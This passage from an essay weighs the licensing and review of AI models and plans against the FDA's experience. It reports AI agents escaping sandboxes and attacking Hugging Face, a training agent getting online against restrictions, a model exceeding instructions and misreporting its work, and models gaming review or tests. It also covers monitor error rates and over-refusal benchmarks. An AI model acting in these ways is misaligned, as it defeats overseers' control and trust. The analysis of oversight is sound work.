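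Ethics boards can be checked against each other, as when 43 of them judged the same plan, but the FDA's structure rules out this kind of comparison. Mistakes in self-driving cars can be found and fixed after approval, because each car records what it does on every trip and its maker can correct the whole fleet overnight. A pill stays the same after approval, and a regulator who approves one too early has to rely on doctors to notice the harm.

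## When waiting is worth its cost, and the licensing of AI models

Waymo can correct the software in all its taxis overnight, but nobody can undo the felling of an ancient forest. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people can't reverse a decision and will soon know more, waiting has a benefit that comparing today's expected gains and losses leaves out. Economists call this benefit option value.

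### A worked example

Suppose a proposal has an 80 per cent chance of being good. A good one will save 100 lives a year for the next ten years. A bad one will kill 2,000 people, and nobody will be able to stop it once it begins. Approving it now saves 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 2,000, or 400 lives on average. The simple rule sets the approval bar at 67 per cent here, so a reviewer who had to decide today should approve.

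Now suppose a one-year study would show whether the proposal is good. A reviewer who waits for it loses the 100 lives a good proposal would save in the first year, but avoids the 2,000 deaths a bad one would cause. Waiting saves 0.8 × 900, or 720 lives on average, which is much better than approving at once, though changing a single number can make immediate approval the better choice.

| | Approve now | Wait a year |
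|---|---|---|
| As described | 400 | 720 |
| The reviewer can stop a bad proposal after 200 deaths | 760 | 720 |
| The study reveals nothing | 400 | 320 |

If the reviewer can withdraw a bad proposal early, approving it by mistake does less harm than delaying the decision for a study. If a year-long study reveals nothing, the reviewer gives up a year of benefits and still has to decide with the same uncertainty.

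The study's option value is 400 lives, the difference between 720 with its evidence and 320 without it. All of that value comes from the one case in five in which the study changes the decision, so a reviewer who asks for more data should be able to name a result that would lead to a refusal. In this example, waiting would do as well as approving now even if the study caught only one bad proposal in five.

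Deaths during the wait are irreversible too, so irreversible harm doesn't by itself favour waiting. Waiting also gains nothing if the evidence comes only from use, as it does for fatal crashes of self-driving cars. In that case the reviewer can learn more by approving the proposal on a small scale.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

Many environmental laws rest on a simpler idea, the precautionary principle, which the Philippine judges applied to Golden Rice. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to that, since hardly anyone waits for full certainty before acting. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Statement issued by a group of scientists and campaigners in 1998, puts the burden of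 proof on whoever proposes an activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Closing Germany's reactors removed the risk of an accident but added a risk from coal smoke, so a government that refused any unproven risk could neither have closed them nor kept them running. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They remember vivid disasters, and they fear new dangers more than familiar ones. He accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes. If nobody can estimate the probabilities and one option has a far worse possible outcome, it may be sensible to avoid that option, as long as avoiding it isn't itself ruinous.

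*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues, proposes another narrow version, which applies only to harm that could be total and could spread. They argue that averages mislead when a single loss cannot be recovered from. If each new technology carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation, a society that approved 1,000 of them would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying itself, however large the average benefit. They would apply the principle to genetically modified crops, whose seeds and genes can travel, but not to a nuclear power station, where even a terrible accident does limited damage.

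Few plant scientists would accept their conclusion about crops, which mostly do badly without a farmer. The dispute shows that somebody still has to judge which imagined disasters are plausible. The rule also gives no guidance when refusing risks ruin too, for example if the refused technology would have stopped a pandemic.

### A painkiller and a mosquito

Suppose a new painkiller might cause heart attacks, as Vioxx did. Under the strong principle a regulator should refuse it, but refusing also violates the principle, because some patients will then bleed to death on older painkillers. Taleb's version doesn't apply, because one patient's heart attack doesn't cause another's and the harm stops when the company withdraws the drug. The regulator is left to weigh benefits and harms in the ordinary way, and the power to withdraw the drug favours approving it and watching closely.

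A gene drive, by contrast, is a genetic change that an animal passes to nearly all of its offspring rather than half, so it can spread through a wild population by itself. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. Once released, the drive could cross borders, and it might be impossible to recall. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, so Sunstein's objection that refusing also carries risks applies here.

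A gene drive meets Taleb's condition about spreading, but probably not the one about ruin. There are some 3,500 species of mosquito, and losing one could harm the animals that eat it without threatening civilisation. Option value is a more practical guide. Researchers could learn a good deal from trials in larger cages, and then from releasing a version designed to die out after a few generations. Each stage would justify the delay only if its results could stop the project, because each year of testing means losing however many lives the drive would have saved that year.

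### Should AI models need a licence?

An AI model can resemble either the painkiller or the mosquito. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), copies can spread and nobody can withdraw them all.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American senators in 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable models. Later that year Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop recommended FDA-style oversight in a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Interviewed by Hendrix (2023) for *An FDA for AI?*, they praised the FDA for overseeing a drug from early development until after it goes on sale, and for putting the burden of proof on the company. A drug company has to show the FDA that its product is safe, while Britain's AI Safety Institute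 had to find a model's faults itself.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that drug-style approval fits advanced AI poorly. This is the same Daniel Carpenter whose work on the FDA's reputation appears above.

A drug is a single molecule, so results from thousands of patients build up a record of its effects. Developers and customers keep changing an AI model after release, by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and any of these changes can alter the risk. A regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product, and whether evidence about the old version still counts. It is also unclear when a model should need approval. A rejected drug goes unused, but a thief can run a rejected model, so a regulator might have to approve the training as well as the sale.

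Drug reviewers also know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they will happen. Nobody can yet list the ways an advanced AI model might do harm or estimate how likely each one is. Testers mostly look for failures they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model might learn to behave well during tests.

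Harm from AI could also cross borders, so a country with strict rules would still be exposed to models from a lax one. Enforcement is hard even with drugs. Five years after the FDA approved the new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI models. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect it, and the cost may keep the number of developers small. They suggest that governments start with registration and incident reports, and learn from those which risks they can measure. The FDA developed this way. From 1906 the government could act against bad medicines only after they were on sale, and it gained the power to check them beforehand decades later. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience has a serious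 weakness, because society may not recover from the worst accidents. Taleb's argument is also strongest for accidents of this kind.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws more favourable lessons, though it takes no position on whether there should be a new agency. Before the FDA required evidence, companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked, and AI Now thinks AI developers are in a similar position today. It also argues that regulators have the most power before a product goes on sale, because afterwards a large technology company can treat fines as a cost of doing business. It expects FDA-style review to work best for particular uses of AI and worst for the general models on which they are built.

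AI Now complains that AI policy has concentrated on safety while evidence of AI's benefits is scarce. This is its most useful point for estimating wrongful rejections, because reviewers who test a model only for danger cannot estimate what people would lose if it were refused. Requiring proof of benefits could slow approval, but it would also give reviewers the figure they need to see whether they are being too strict.

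### Objections to an FDA for AI

The debate returned in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", as with drugs. In reply, the essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the drug lag as a warning and argues that delaying an advanced model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because a model is useful across the whole economy.

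The essay points out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval, while AI models are often released and superseded within 10 to 15 months. Most of the drug's time goes on laboratory work and trials, so the comparison exaggerates how long a review would take. But a six-month review would still take up about half of such a model's useful life.

The essay doesn't estimate the cost of delaying a model, which depends on the next-best alternative, usually the previous model. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that it did about as well on an independent index as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship from September, at $1.01 a task instead of $6.24. A firm with 10,000 such tasks a month would lose about $52,000 for each month that a reviewer held Sol back. Across the economy the loss could be large,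 but it is far less than the value of having AI at all. The loss would be greater if the delayed model could do something important that no earlier model could.

The Cato Institute also opposes drug-style approval, but in 2026 it mainly complained that the government had introduced something worse without admitting it. A White House order had set up voluntary tests for advanced models and barred interpreting them as a licensing scheme. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. When the company widened access to Fable and a related model, Mythos, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic couldn't enforce this, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable returned several weeks later with tighter safeguards, which pass requests to a weaker model more often.

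According to Cato, another private organisation claimed to have found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government relied on verbal evidence without an expert report. Nobody outside knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private because there was no appeal. Cato wants Congress to write clear rules that cover only significant risks and require public reasons for each decision.

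The suspension may have been worthwhile, since Anthropic improved the safeguards in the meantime. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know how likely misuse was or how much the changes reduced the risk. The FDA at least now publishes letters explaining why it turned drugs down.

### Calculating the cost of delaying advanced AI

Some researchers have tried to calculate how long to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

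He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. More generally, if m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀). The result changes greatly with the assumptions.

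| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after a successful launch | 97% |
| 60 years instead of 1,400 | 33% |
| 1,400 years, each counting 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| The same, with life after the launch twice as good | 72% |

Even with a risk of just under 97 per cent that everyone would die immediately, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 42. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying now. He adjusts for this in later models, which favour somewhat longer delays.

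The comparison above is between launching now and never launching. If research makes superintelligence safer over time, people should wait another year whenever they would gain more from the lower risk than they would lose from that year's deaths. With Bostrom's life expectancies and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delay is about nine years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and about four years if it falls by 50 per cent a year. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, launching immediately is best. The best delay is longest at moderate rates of progress, because fast progress soon makes a launch safe enough and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for.

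However, Bostrom's simple model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, but about 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or less than 1 in 100. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 10 per cent and would fall to 9 per cent in a year. At Bostrom's death rate, deaths during the wait would lower the average person's chance of survival by about 2.3 percentage points, while the safer launch would raise it by only one, so people should launch now. At the actual death rate, deaths during the wait would lower it by only about 0.7 points, so they should wait.

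Bostrom also considers safety tests, which bring his argument close to Arrow and Fisher's. He thinks safety research will speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, so under many assumptions he recommends finishing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. The length of the pause should depend on test results, so testing helps only if whoever is in charge is willing to act on them. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe passes each test 80 per cent of the time, so passing a few tests is weak evidence of safety, while repeated failures are a strong reason to wait.

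The Stanford economist Charles Jones did a similar calculation for economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People value a year of life at six times their annual spending, so the risk is as bad for them as losing 6 per cent of their spending. The growth is worth 10 per cent, so they should use the AI. As they get richer, they value life more highly compared with spending, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' spending, because the loss and the gain are then equal.

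When that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they will be 55 times richer and will have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start. Bostrom notes that people should accept much more risk in Jones's model if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money does.

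Both calculations leave out all or most of the value of future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if all possible future people count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets that view aside. In a note above the online version, he warns that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider factors he has left out. A commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper as support for speeding up anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats it as an argument for speeding up and finds that position abhorrent.

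The release date that suits a developer may also differ from the one that suits everybody else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept a higher one. This is an argument for an outside reviewer, though a reviewer worried about blame might delay a release for too long. None of these calculations estimates how much would be lost by holding back an ordinary AI model for a few weeks, which might not delay superintelligence at all.

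### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused twice in September 2026, and there is some evidence of what each delay achieved. On 20 September it found that an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, had got online and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and restarted on 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

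In the meantime, OpenAI's staff used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training systems. The agents found flaws in almost all of the few internet connections OpenAI had kept open for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes AI training, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company fixed these flaws and decided to train its best models without internet access until its safeguards improved. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities. A delay of less than two weeks gave OpenAI evidence that changed its decision, as Arrow and Fisher's argument requires.

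In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to Kapoor's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns* (2026), tests had shown that it could go beyond users' instructions and report its work inaccurately. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, after a gap that Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described as nearly two months. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and by then also had newer models from Anthropic and Google, so the wait probably did them little harm.

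InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI put the new model in its "critical" category for cybersecurity risk, and that it was the company's first public model to rate "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour rather than its abilities, and the replacement was no weaker, so a licensing rule based only on what a model can do might have missed the problem. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose the pass mark and had a commercial reason to release something soon. Its willingness to shelve a model is reassuring, but doesn't show that the replacement was safe enough.

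On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination between companies and then between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordination is harder, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and removes only its own share of the risk. If every company slowed down together, the risk would fall further, but the delay would hurt users more because they would have no newer model to switch to. By mid-November Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released new models, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's had arrived days before Anthropic was due to list its shares.

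## Whether the argument carries over to plans made by AI

A government might license an AI model once for each version, but a model working as an agent can propose hundreds of actions a day, and somebody or something has to decide which of them go ahead. Dalrymple and Drexler want a reviewer to judge an AI's plans before anyone acts on them. A critic of drug regulation would expect that reviewer to be too cautious. Applied to AI, the critic's argument has five steps:

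1. Reviewers of AI plans will approve some bad plans and refuse some good ones.
2. The good plans they refuse would have done real good.
3. Nobody will see that loss.
4. Reviewers who respond to the harm they can see will therefore be too strict.
5. So reviewers should treat the planner as fallible and not assume that it is adversarial.

The first four steps follow the case against the FDA. The fifth is new, because nobody defends the FDA's caution by claiming that drug companies want to harm patients.

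### Reviewers do make both mistakes

Coding agents provide the best evidence, because they ask for permission often. Anthropic's Claude Code writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it used to ask before each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

To find out how carefully people read approval requests, Anthropic paid for a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, who didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request was for a plainly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which now makes these decisions by default for most subscribers, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic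 sells the product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

The automated check also blocks harmless actions. A quick first stage stops anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first stopped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for an earlier version, measured on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work and 52 dangerous ones in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

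| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17 per cent comes from about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be half that or nearly double. The same check did far worse in an outside test on deliberately ambiguous requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the check blocked 19.8 per cent of harmless actions and missed 81 per cent of dangerous ones. Anthropic had already found that in most of the check's misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as covered by the user's instructions, an error that ambiguous requests would make more likely.

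Models also act as reviewers when they decide whether to answer a request. For *XSTest* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. In *OR-Bench* (2025), Justin Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on a much larger collection and found that models which refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. Both papers used harmless questions that models were likely to refuse, so the rates are much higher than a typical user would meet, but the trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones is real.

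The evidence therefore supports the first step, with a qualification. People who review one small action after another hardly ever refuse anything, so nearly all their mistakes are wrongful approvals. But when Claude Code proposes a whole plan before starting work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of those rejections must be mistakes, though many are probably requests for changes, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the plans were good.

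### What a refused plan was worth

When Anthropic's check blocks a harmless action, Claude is told why and usually finds another way to do the job. The loss is often a single retry, which is tiny compared with what a patient loses by going without a heart drug.

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At the error rates above, adding the second stage would let through about 81,000 more harmless actions and about 104 more dangerous ones in every million. It is therefore worth adding only if a missed danger does less harm than about 780 wrongful blocks. If each block wastes a few seconds of computer time, 780 of them do less harm than one deleted database, and the first stage alone looks better.

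But strictness has another drawback here. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In a session of harmless work, it would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. A stricter check could therefore leave more decisions to users, who are worse reviewers because they approve nearly everything.

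Larger plans can be worth far more than a retry, but a reviewer rarely knows how much. A drug company has to measure its drug's benefit before it applies, while an AI's plan, like a research protocol, comes with only a prediction. Even after a plan is carried out, its benefit can be hard to measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes each engineer made to its programs. It examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before the company merges it into the program. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

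He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to the AI tools, and the rest to things that changed for everybody. They checked whether engineers had simply cut their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61. But they had no measure of what the extra changes accomplished. If many of them were worth little, refusing a good one would usually do little harm.

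Mathematics is a clearer case, because a correct proof of an open problem is obviously worth something. Nobody needs permission to publish a proof, but mathematicians act as reviewers when they decide which proofs to trust and build on. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, by a model it had not released. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced something the company thought worth publishing for roughly one in eleven.

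Mathematicians disagree about how much the collection is worth. Michael Douglas of Harvard said its publication began a new era. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). So the second step is right about some plans, but the number of plans that reviewers reject is a poor measure of how much people lose.

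### Who would notice

Unlike most patients who miss out on a drug, someone whose coding agent stops halfway through a job notices at once, and can complain or change the settings. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and about half of active users of its command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. These users have noticed that review slows them down and have chosen to skip some or all of it.

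The company that He and colleagues studied had made the harm from rejecting changes easier to see than the harm from approving bad ones. It set a target for the number of merged changes, so every change that a reviewer held up counted against the target, but it set no similar target for defects. A critic of the FDA would like the agency to count its delays as carefully.

Some losses would still be invisible. If an AI designs a better trial of a cancer drug and a cautious reviewer turns it down, the patients it would have saved won't know about it. The expectation of refusal may also deter people from asking for help with some kinds of work. A correct proof could also be discarded without anyone knowing it was correct. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing in OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it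 to him, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The third step therefore holds best where the person who asks for a plan isn't the one who would benefit from it. That covers little of what coding agents do today, but it would cover many of the plans Dalrymple has in mind.

### Is review too strict?

AI has already done the sort of visible harm that makes reviewers cautious. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) recalls that in July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack had a named victim and a detailed record, and in September, according to Axios, Senator Josh Hawley opened an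 investigation. This fits the pattern Schmidt described, since a reviewer who wrongly stops an agent can expect no such attention.

But in everyday software work, review has become looser. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the average reviewer had twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before the target | April 2026 |
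|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the AI-related code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared once the paper adjusted for who contributed the changes, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat its work. But for developers who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without explicit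 review, and that reviewers passed those from outsiders faster than those from a project's core members.

When people do review AI-written code, they may work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

Looser review did no obvious damage at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, and engineers were no more likely to open a bug fix after merging an AI-written change than to open a new feature. This is some evidence that the older review was stricter than necessary. He and colleagues treat it cautiously because their measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The measures would also miss anything a planner had hidden on purpose.

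In mathematics, reviewers lack time more than willingness to approve. At a week per manuscript, checking all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts would take an expert about 14 years. A computer can check proofs that have been translated into Lean, a formal language, but only about 42 per cent of the main results have been translated. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors. OpenAI's experience supports this expectation. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company published attempts at ten research problems in February and later said that at least five were probably correct, but that experts had found a mistake in one it had been confident about.

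People still need to read a formally checked proof, because the check covers only what the formal version states. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper didn't match its Lean version. Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a different solution from the paper's. According to the same article, OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it's correct. If the proof is right, other researchers are losing time while they wait, but the committee is producing evidence in the meantime.

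So the fourth step is false of much AI review, though it is true of some. Companies that want their software sooner put pressure on reviewers to approve, much as user fees put pressure on the FDA. Review is probably too strict in some places, but one would have to show that for each kind of plan.

### A thousand plans

Even if reviewers are too strict, it doesn't follow that they should rule out the possibility that the planner is adversarial. A numerical example with invented figures shows that these are separate questions.

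Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, 800 good and 200 bad. Approving a good plan gains 1, and approving a bad one loses 5. Under the simple rule, a plan should be approved only if its chance of being good is above 5/6, or 83 per cent. Only 80 per cent of these plans are good, so approving them all would lose 200, and some review is worthwhile. A loose reviewer approves 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones, while a strict reviewer approves 60 per cent and 1 per cent.

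| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose reviewer | 720 | 20 | 720 − 100 = 620 |
| Strict reviewer | 480 | 2 | 480 − 10 = 470 |

The loose reviewer does better by 150. The strict one rejects 240 good plans that the loose one would approve, to avoid 18 more bad ones. Of those 258 plans, 93 per cent are good, which is well above the bar. But anyone who looked only at failures after approval would count 20 for the loose reviewer and two for the strict one, and would probably conclude, wrongly, that the strict one did better.

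Suppose that an adversarial planner adds five harmful plans written to look good. The loose reviewer passes each of them half the time, so 2.5 get through on average. The strict reviewer passes each a fifth of the time, so one gets through on average. Which reviewer is better then depends on how much harm each planted plan does.

| Harm done by each planted plan | Loose reviewer | Strict reviewer |
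|---|---|---|
| 20 | 570 | 450 |
| 100 | 370 | 370 |
| 300 | −130 | 170 |
| 1,000 | −1,880 | −530 |

The strict reviewer does better once each planted plan causes a loss of more than 100. Five plans among 1,005 are enough to reverse the result, although the other 1,000 are unchanged. The strict reviewer still refuses 320 good plans, which is a real loss, but strictness now prevents greater harm.

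Above 470, even the strict reviewer is too inaccurate to do more good than harm, so refusing every plan would be better. People would need some other protection, such as limits on what any plan can do, before it made sense to approve anything.

These figures assume that the planner is certainly adversarial. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the average harm from the planted plans falls by a factor of 100, and strict review is better only when each planted plan would do more harm than 10,000 ordinary plans would do good. A coding agent doing routine work could hardly do that much harm, but an agent that controls a power grid or orders materials for a biology laboratory perhaps could. A reviewer therefore has to multiply the chance that the planner is adversarial by the harm it could do, which the fifth step of the argument leaves out. Reviewers who refuse too many good plans have misjudged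 how much is lost through caution, but that is not evidence of what the planner is trying to do.

The evidence on that is limited. Anthropic says that it doesn't currently see its models pursuing goals of their own in practice, and that it tuned its check to catch honest mistakes and overeager attempts to help. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. METR thought that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, which is very different from wanting to hurt Hugging Face. But 700 agents joining an attack isn't an ordinary mistake, and a reviewer who had treated them as careless would have expected far less harm than they caused.

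The bar can also vary from plan to plan, as it can from disease to disease. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 plans touch anything a planted plan could use to do serious damage, and that the strict reviewer handles those while the loose reviewer takes the other 900. If each group has the usual mix of good and bad plans, the total gain before any planted harm is 605, only 15 less than with loose review throughout. An adversary's five plans would have to be in the strict reviewer's group to do serious damage, so only one would get through. This arrangement beats strict review of everything at any level of harm, and it beats loose review once the harm from each planted plan exceeds 10. But somebody has to know which 100 plans are dangerous. Claude Code uses a simple version of this arrangement. It reads files and edits the project's own files without the automated check, because the user can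 see and undo the edits.

### Four differences from drugs

The example treats a refused plan as a total loss, as a refused drug nearly can be. But an AI can often write another version in minutes, so a good plan may come back with its problem fixed. If redrafting loses a tenth of the plan's value, refusing a good plan loses 0.1 instead of 1. The strict reviewer's total then rises to 758 and the loose reviewer's to 692, even with no adversary. The strict reviewer does better whenever redrafting loses less than about 37 per cent of the plan's value. This is a strong reason for a higher bar on AI plans than on drugs, although it assumes that bad plans aren't also resubmitted until one gets through.

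The saving also depends on the reviewer explaining what was wrong. A planner that is told only that its plan was rejected may drop a good idea or change the wrong part of it. Some plans also can't wait for a second attempt, such as an agent's plan to stop a cyberattack in progress.

The errors in one planner's plans also tend to be correlated. Drug companies work on different molecules, so a flaw in one firm's trial seldom affects another's, but when one model writes all the plans, a single misunderstanding can spoil many of them. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign in a calculation had invalidated one manuscript's argument, and the other two depended on it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said he wasn't surprised to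 see an error spread this way.

Correlated errors don't by themselves change the average loss. In the example, the loose reviewer approves 20 bad plans on average, whether the errors are independent or all 200 bad plans get through together one time in ten. Correlated errors justify a higher bar when many failures at once do more harm than the same failures spread out, as when a company can survive 20 faulty changes but not 200. But finding one fault can reveal the others. Mathematicians withdrew three manuscripts after finding a single sign error. If the reviewer can approve a few plans first and withdraw the rest when one fails, correlated errors may even justify a lower bar for the first few.

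Automated reviewers make this problem worse if they share the planner's blind spots. Anthropic's check runs on a Claude model, and so does the agent whose actions it checks. In the study by He and colleagues, 84 per cent of pull requests went through automated review while AI was writing nearly all of them. Two models can agree because they have learned the same mistake, so a model's approval is weaker evidence than approval from someone with a different background.

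A third difference is that the planner may shape its plans to pass review, since it often writes both the plan and the case for approving it. A plan should therefore have to look better to be approved, because its apparent quality is weaker evidence that it is good. This risk also changes which evidence should count. Anthropic's check is given the user's instructions and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, and it did better without them in the company's tests. Drug reviewers follow a similar principle when they inspect trial sites themselves.

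If the planner learns from refusals, the strict reviewer's advantage could also shrink, because the one-fifth pass rate in the example holds only while the planner can't improve on it. A stricter standard is then a poor defence compared with evidence the planner doesn't control.

Finally, a single approved plan might do irreversible harm. By Arrow and Fisher's argument, that possibility raises the bar for approval if waiting will bring useful evidence. Most plans don't carry this risk. An engineer can undo a faulty change to a program, and a wrong proof does little damage if mathematicians find the error before others build on it. The case for a very high bar applies to the few plans that could do permanent damage on a large scale. Extending it to all plans would cause the kind of losses that critics of the FDA complain about.

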